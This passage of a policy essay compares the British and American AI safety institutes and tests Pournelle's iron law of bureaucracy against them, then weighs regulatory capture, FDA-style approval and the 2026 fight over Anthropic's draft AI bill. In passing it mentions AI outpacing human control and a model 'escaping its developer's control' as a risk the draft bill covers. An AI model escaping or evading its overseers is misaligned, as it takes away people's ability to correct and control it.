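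Two months later, the institute's directors warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and published it the same day. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute.

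Researchers who cared only about the goal would probably have written much the same letter. A sceptic could say that warnings serve an institute's own interests, since an institute that studies a danger becomes more important as the danger grows. But the Treasury had already announced the £120 million a month before the letter, and METR had just reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

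### The United States

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress never authorized or funded it. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked there, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the department had to pay for it with "couch change" from its existing budget, and that the staff was always very small. He says he cost the government nothing because Stanford had lent him. Even so, the staff did some of the intended work. In late 2024, they and their British colleagues tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

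Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February, and job cuts at NIST threatened some of the remaining staff. On June 3 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that Lutnick, "under the direction of President Trump", would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

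Lutnick gave openly political reasons for renaming the institute. He complained that censorship and regulation had long been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through rival countries' AI. CAISI would remain within NIST and become the industry's main government contact for testing, according to a NIST presentation (2025).

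Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the core mission under a new name. Both views had some merit, since tests for weapons and hacking had been part of the old job, while the emphasis on helping American companies compete was new. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones, a result that suited the new emphasis.

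The centre's position became much worse in 2026, when it lost two directors. In April the government hired a new director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST (2026) had announced Raman's arrival from Purdue University only two weeks before.

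By then the public had stopped hearing about the centre's results. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and ABC News put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. It was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

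### Who changed the purpose

Elected leaders and their appointees made nearly all the visible changes at both institutes. The clearest example is the latest American renaming. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies in general to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so NASA had to revise its introduction to the subject, now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated). The managers of a tiny centre at NIST are very unlikely to have arranged such a broad change to protect their jobs.

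The two institutes can be roughly compared because they started in the same month, recruited similar people for similar work and tested models together. If internal promotions determined how such institutes change, the two should have changed in similar ways. Instead, British ministers narrowed the remit a little, paid for more testing and publicized an alarming letter, while American officials replaced the directors and stopped the reports. The largest difference between the institutes was the politicians overseeing them. Two cases are limited evidence, and the American institute had less money from the start, though that was also a political choice.

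British researchers seem to have kept control of most of their work, within limits that ministers set. American researchers may still choose how to test a model, but they no longer decide whether the public learns the result. The American centre has also gained neither the money nor the permanence that people devoted to the organization itself would want. In both countries, political redirection, which was mild in Britain and severe in the United States, explains the change of purpose better than Pournelle's law does.

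The British institute has also done better than the studies of agency survival would suggest. The Conservatives created it, and Labour kept it and gave it more money, perhaps because its work became more useful to ministers as AI advanced.

### Changing in order to survive

A defender of the law could reply that leaders devoted to the organization will accept any name and mission that keeps it alive. The official announcements can't rule this out, because they would credit a minister or president no matter who had the idea. The British institute's managers may have suggested the word "security", guessing that a government eager for economic growth would find the institute easier to support under that name. They might also have moved staff off work on bias before Kyle made the change official.

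But managers devoted to the goal could have done the same if a new name let them go on testing dangerous models. The useful evidence comes from cases where leaders could not protect both the work and the organization and had to choose. Leaders devoted to the goal would keep running awkward tests even if that put jobs and funding at risk, while those devoted to the organization would drop them.

Internal documents could settle much of this. A memo in which managers offered to end a line of research before any minister asked would support Pournelle. If the instruction came from a minister's office and staff then objected, that would point to political redirection. The order of events also matters, because managers often write the instructions that ministers later sign.

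Departures are informative only if the reasons for them are known. They would support the law if researchers left because their own managers buried results, while those managers stayed and were promoted, but not if politicians pushed out managers and researchers alike. The April firing looks like interference from above, but Fall's resignation could fit either account, depending on whether he objected to the publication ban, lacked money or wanted another job.

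Lists of the tests each institute ran before and after it was renamed would be the most direct evidence. Staff who only obeyed orders would drop just the tests those orders covered, while managers anxious to please would also quietly drop others that might embarrass the government or a favoured company. In Britain, the persuasion study suggests that managers did not cut everything outside the new list of security risks. In the United States, the publication ban makes the comparison difficult because outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished test continued or ended.

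The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office refused to release key documents on its voluntary framework for testing AI, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The documents might show which tests the centre's staff wanted and which ones their superiors removed, though they do not concern the 2025 renaming.

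More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the American centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political advisers could alter or mute the findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A manager's response could reveal something about their motives, because one devoted to the organization should find closer ties attractive, while one devoted to its goal would first want a guarantee that the centre could publish results the White House disliked.

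## AI regulators and the charge of regulatory capture

Neither institute can fine a company or forbid it to release a model. A regulator can, so companies and politicians have more reason to pressure its staff, and the staff have more power to misuse. In his 2024 essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described how such an agency might lose its purpose. The essay does not name Pournelle, but part of its argument is close to the iron law.

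### Ball's imagined agency

Ball's example was the Frontier Model Division, which the California bill SB 1047 would have created to guard against catastrophes from the most expensive AI models. In the version he discussed, companies would send safety certificates to the division, which would file them but could not approve or reject a model. Ball argued that the FBI and other agencies would step in if AI-assisted attacks on water plants became common. If such attacks stayed rare, the division's staff would have very little to do, yet they would want to prove their value.

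Ball then supposes that parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils, and some of their employees lose their jobs. Teachers' unions and legislators ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The division has no authority over schooling, but it oversees the models used for teaching, and its budget may depend on seeming helpful. So its officials re-examine the certificates, doubt a company's assurances, and demand internal records or press for a lawsuit. Grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

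The bill also gave the division a less visible way to expand its authority. The rules covered a new model only if it cost at least $100 million to train. For a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further for a particular use), the only test was the amount of computing power, and the division could change that threshold at will. Ball saw no reason why it couldn't set the threshold low enough to cover nearly any model in education or legal services.

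| Step in Ball's story | What drives it |
|---|---|
| With few catastrophes to prevent, staff look for something to police | The staff, as in the iron law |
| Unions and legislators ask about AI in schools | Outside pressure |
| Staff re-examine old certificates to protect their budget | Both |
| Legislators reward the division with staff and powers | Outside pressure |
| The division lowers its own threshold to cover more models | The staff, perhaps under pressure |

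Even the steps the staff initiate differ from Pournelle's account, because nobody in the story takes control from anybody else. An official who sincerely feared AI, much like one of Downs's advocates, might also see a danger in tutoring software and ask for more power to deal with it. The story also treats the case where attacks are common too briefly. The FBI mostly investigates attacks after they happen, while the bill was meant to prevent them.

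A commenter under the essay shared Ball's concerns but feared something worse if no agency existed. In the commenter's example, a teacher uses AI to help cover up a crime against pupils, and an interest group exploits the outrage. An existing agency would make small concessions to look active. Without one, politicians would write new rules in a panic, and these would probably be broader and suffer from the same bad incentives. Ball found the concern reasonable but thought there were much cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency.

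### What California and New York did

California's legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024. The amended bill kept a nine-member board to approve changes to the definition of the models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security.

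A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which created no new regulator. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so it can't widen its own remit in the way Ball feared. Officials still have to decide how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

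New York went further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law and provided for a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. The office will be the nearest thing to Ball's division. Its staff will specialize in frontier models and may have few catastrophes to deal with, so its early requests for money and powers will be worth watching.

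Events have not yet settled the dispute between Ball and the commenter. California did not create an agency, and its next law, SB 53, was weaker than SB 1047, not harsher. But the commenter was predicting what would follow a scandal, and SB 53 grew out of an expert report that Newsom had requested.

### How capture differs

Regulatory capture is the reverse of Ball's story, in which the regulated companies are the victims. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues say capture occurs when a policy harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. An agency that expands to please its own staff or a teachers' union does not meet this definition, because industry's influence did not cause the expansion. Ball recognized capture as a separate danger, and told a commenter that it was quite likely at the Frontier Model Division because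 AI companies would pay for its staff.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. The channel of influence mentioned most often was agenda-setting (15 interviews), such as persuading officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying and private dinners, and ten mentioned companies' influence on academics, who often depend on them for money and computing power. Nine described information management, where companies withhold facts about their models or publicize only flattering ones. The status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in seven.

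Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory, associated with Stigler, that established companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. One of the three argued that AI companies were not yet seeking such protection because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That argument is now much weaker, because Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

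The interviews are better evidence about how companies seek influence than about how much they get. If 15 experts mention one channel and three mention another, the first may just be easier to notice, not more powerful. No American agency was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about what happens to officials after years of dealing with the same few companies.

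### A drug regulator for AI

Some proposals would give a regulator much more power than the Frontier Model Division had. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Under this approach, which the paper calls approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

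The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A company runs more tests when it needs approval, and it follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next medicine. AI companies, which release new models every few months, would have a similar incentive.

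Approval power would solve the idleness problem in Ball's story, since each new model would bring the agency work. But it would also make the agency more valuable to capture. And the career worry that Leaver's hypothesis describes might make its officials too cautious. The public blames them more readily for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for medicines because several conditions hold. The regulator can identify the product and the companies responsible for it. Scientists know many of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. New medicines are hard to develop, test or sell in secret. The industry has few enough companies for a regulator to watch.

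Frontier AI easily meets the last condition but fits several others badly. The product is hard to define when customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. Many companies may contribute to one system, some harms could spread from one system to another, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. They recommend first learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

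A veto over sales alone would also fail to stop AI companies from secretly using unreleased models on their own computers. An unsold medicine harms few people, but an AI model can do harm while its developer uses it internally. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

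Officials who cannot measure a danger can still check whether a company filled in the right forms. An AI regulator could therefore come to focus on procedure even if every official in it were devoted to safety.

### The charge in 2026

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether this was hypocritical, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. Wei and colleagues had already warned that companies' accusations of capture often seem to serve the accusers' interests. Such interests are a reason to examine the charge carefully, but they don't make it false.

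In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

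Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it fell well short of the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also feared that passing the draft would prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put an earlier proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise part of the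 draft.

Sacks criticized the same draft for covering too many companies. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Both criticisms could be right, because a rule can be too weak to stop a dangerous model at a large company and still cost a small company more than it can afford. If a yearly evaluation cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 25% at one that earns $20 million.

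On November 30, Amodei proposed stricter rules: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" as well, according to VandeHei and Allen, and argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs while makers of small custom models could not.

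Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build it. He believes a careful company can lead others to be more careful. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But competition also rewards carelessness, and he thinks developers must slow down because AI is advancing so fast. He opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that covers everyone because voluntary promises bind only those who make them.

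Sacks's objection is strong only if the rules apply to small custom models. Many of these are fine-tuned versions of larger models, so the definition of a covered model matters here as much as it did in SB 1047. But exempting them all would be risky, because users can remove the safeguards from some models they download. The waiting period is harder to explain as a barrier against startups, since it would mostly burden companies whose own models are good enough to speed up their research.

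It is also too early to call the plan capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Amodei is clearly trying to influence policy, but Congress has not passed a law that could harm the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026), a critic of the company, wants AI regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From decay to inaction

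Even if every AI regulator eventually expanded for its own sake or served the companies it oversees, that alone would not show that governments should avoid creating one, because the work would otherwise fall to someone else or go undone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which leaves much of the work to courts. Ball would leave narrow interventions to the attorney general and the police. Without either, the companies would have to police themselves. All of these options rely on bureaucracies, so Pournelle's law is no basis for choosing between them.

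Ball has a reason to prefer the attorney general, but it isn't the iron law. That office has plenty of other cases, so it doesn't need to look for AI risks to stay busy. Courts also wait for others to bring them disputes. But liability mostly applies after the harm is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

How fast a regulator decays and what it achieves first matter more than whether it decays. If an agency does 10 units of good in its first year and 3 fewer each year after that, it does net harm from the fifth year on. Its cumulative good peaks at 22 units after four years and stays positive until the eighth. If the yearly decline is 6 units, the total peaks at 14 after two years and turns negative in the fifth. The slower decline leaves three more years to close the agency before it has done more harm than good overall.

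The timing of the danger matters too. Ball expected AI to clash with powerful professions over 10 to 20 years, and perhaps sooner. If the greatest risks come in the next few years, as Amodei's essay suggests, an agency could do its most useful work before it decays. But new agencies need time to hire experts and write rules, so they may not be most effective in their first years. If the risks come later, the public might trust an agency that has stopped doing its job.

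### Remedies

An expiry date addresses the danger that an agency outlives its usefulness, because the agency closes unless legislators vote to keep it. But regular renewal votes would strengthen the motive in Ball's story, because the staff would need something to show for their work before each one. Each vote would also give companies a chance to bargain for weaker rules.

A narrow statute limits how far an agency's staff can expand its powers. If only legislators can change the definition of a covered model, officials can't extend their authority to school software by moving a threshold. But a fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody at the agency wants it to. This is part of Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ figure. Legislators could instead define frontier models relative to the largest models of the day, but companies would then find it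 harder to know in advance whether the rules applied to them.

Outside evaluators make an agency less dependent on what companies choose to disclose, but an evaluator hired by a company may avoid upsetting it in the hope of another contract. Anthropic's draft would have barred payments that depend on the results, which would not remove that incentive. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the same problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. An AI regulator could likewise collect a fee from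 every large developer and assign the evaluators itself, but AI risks are harder to measure than factory pollution, so the evaluators' work would be harder to check.

A legal duty to publish test results addresses both capture and political redirection, because it makes it easier to notice when a report has been suppressed. The American institute had no such protection when the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing. The law would have to exempt details that would help people attack computers or make weapons, and officials could misuse that exemption. They could also avoid embarrassing results by not running a test, so the law would have to require some specific tests.

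Officials who hope for a well-paid industry job later can go easy on a future employer, a problem that limits on moving between agency and industry are meant to address. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A long ban on such moves could therefore keep out researchers an agency needs and leave more of its senior posts to career administrators. That would reduce the risk of capture but make the takeover Pournelle described more likely. A shorter ban with pay would deter fewer researchers.
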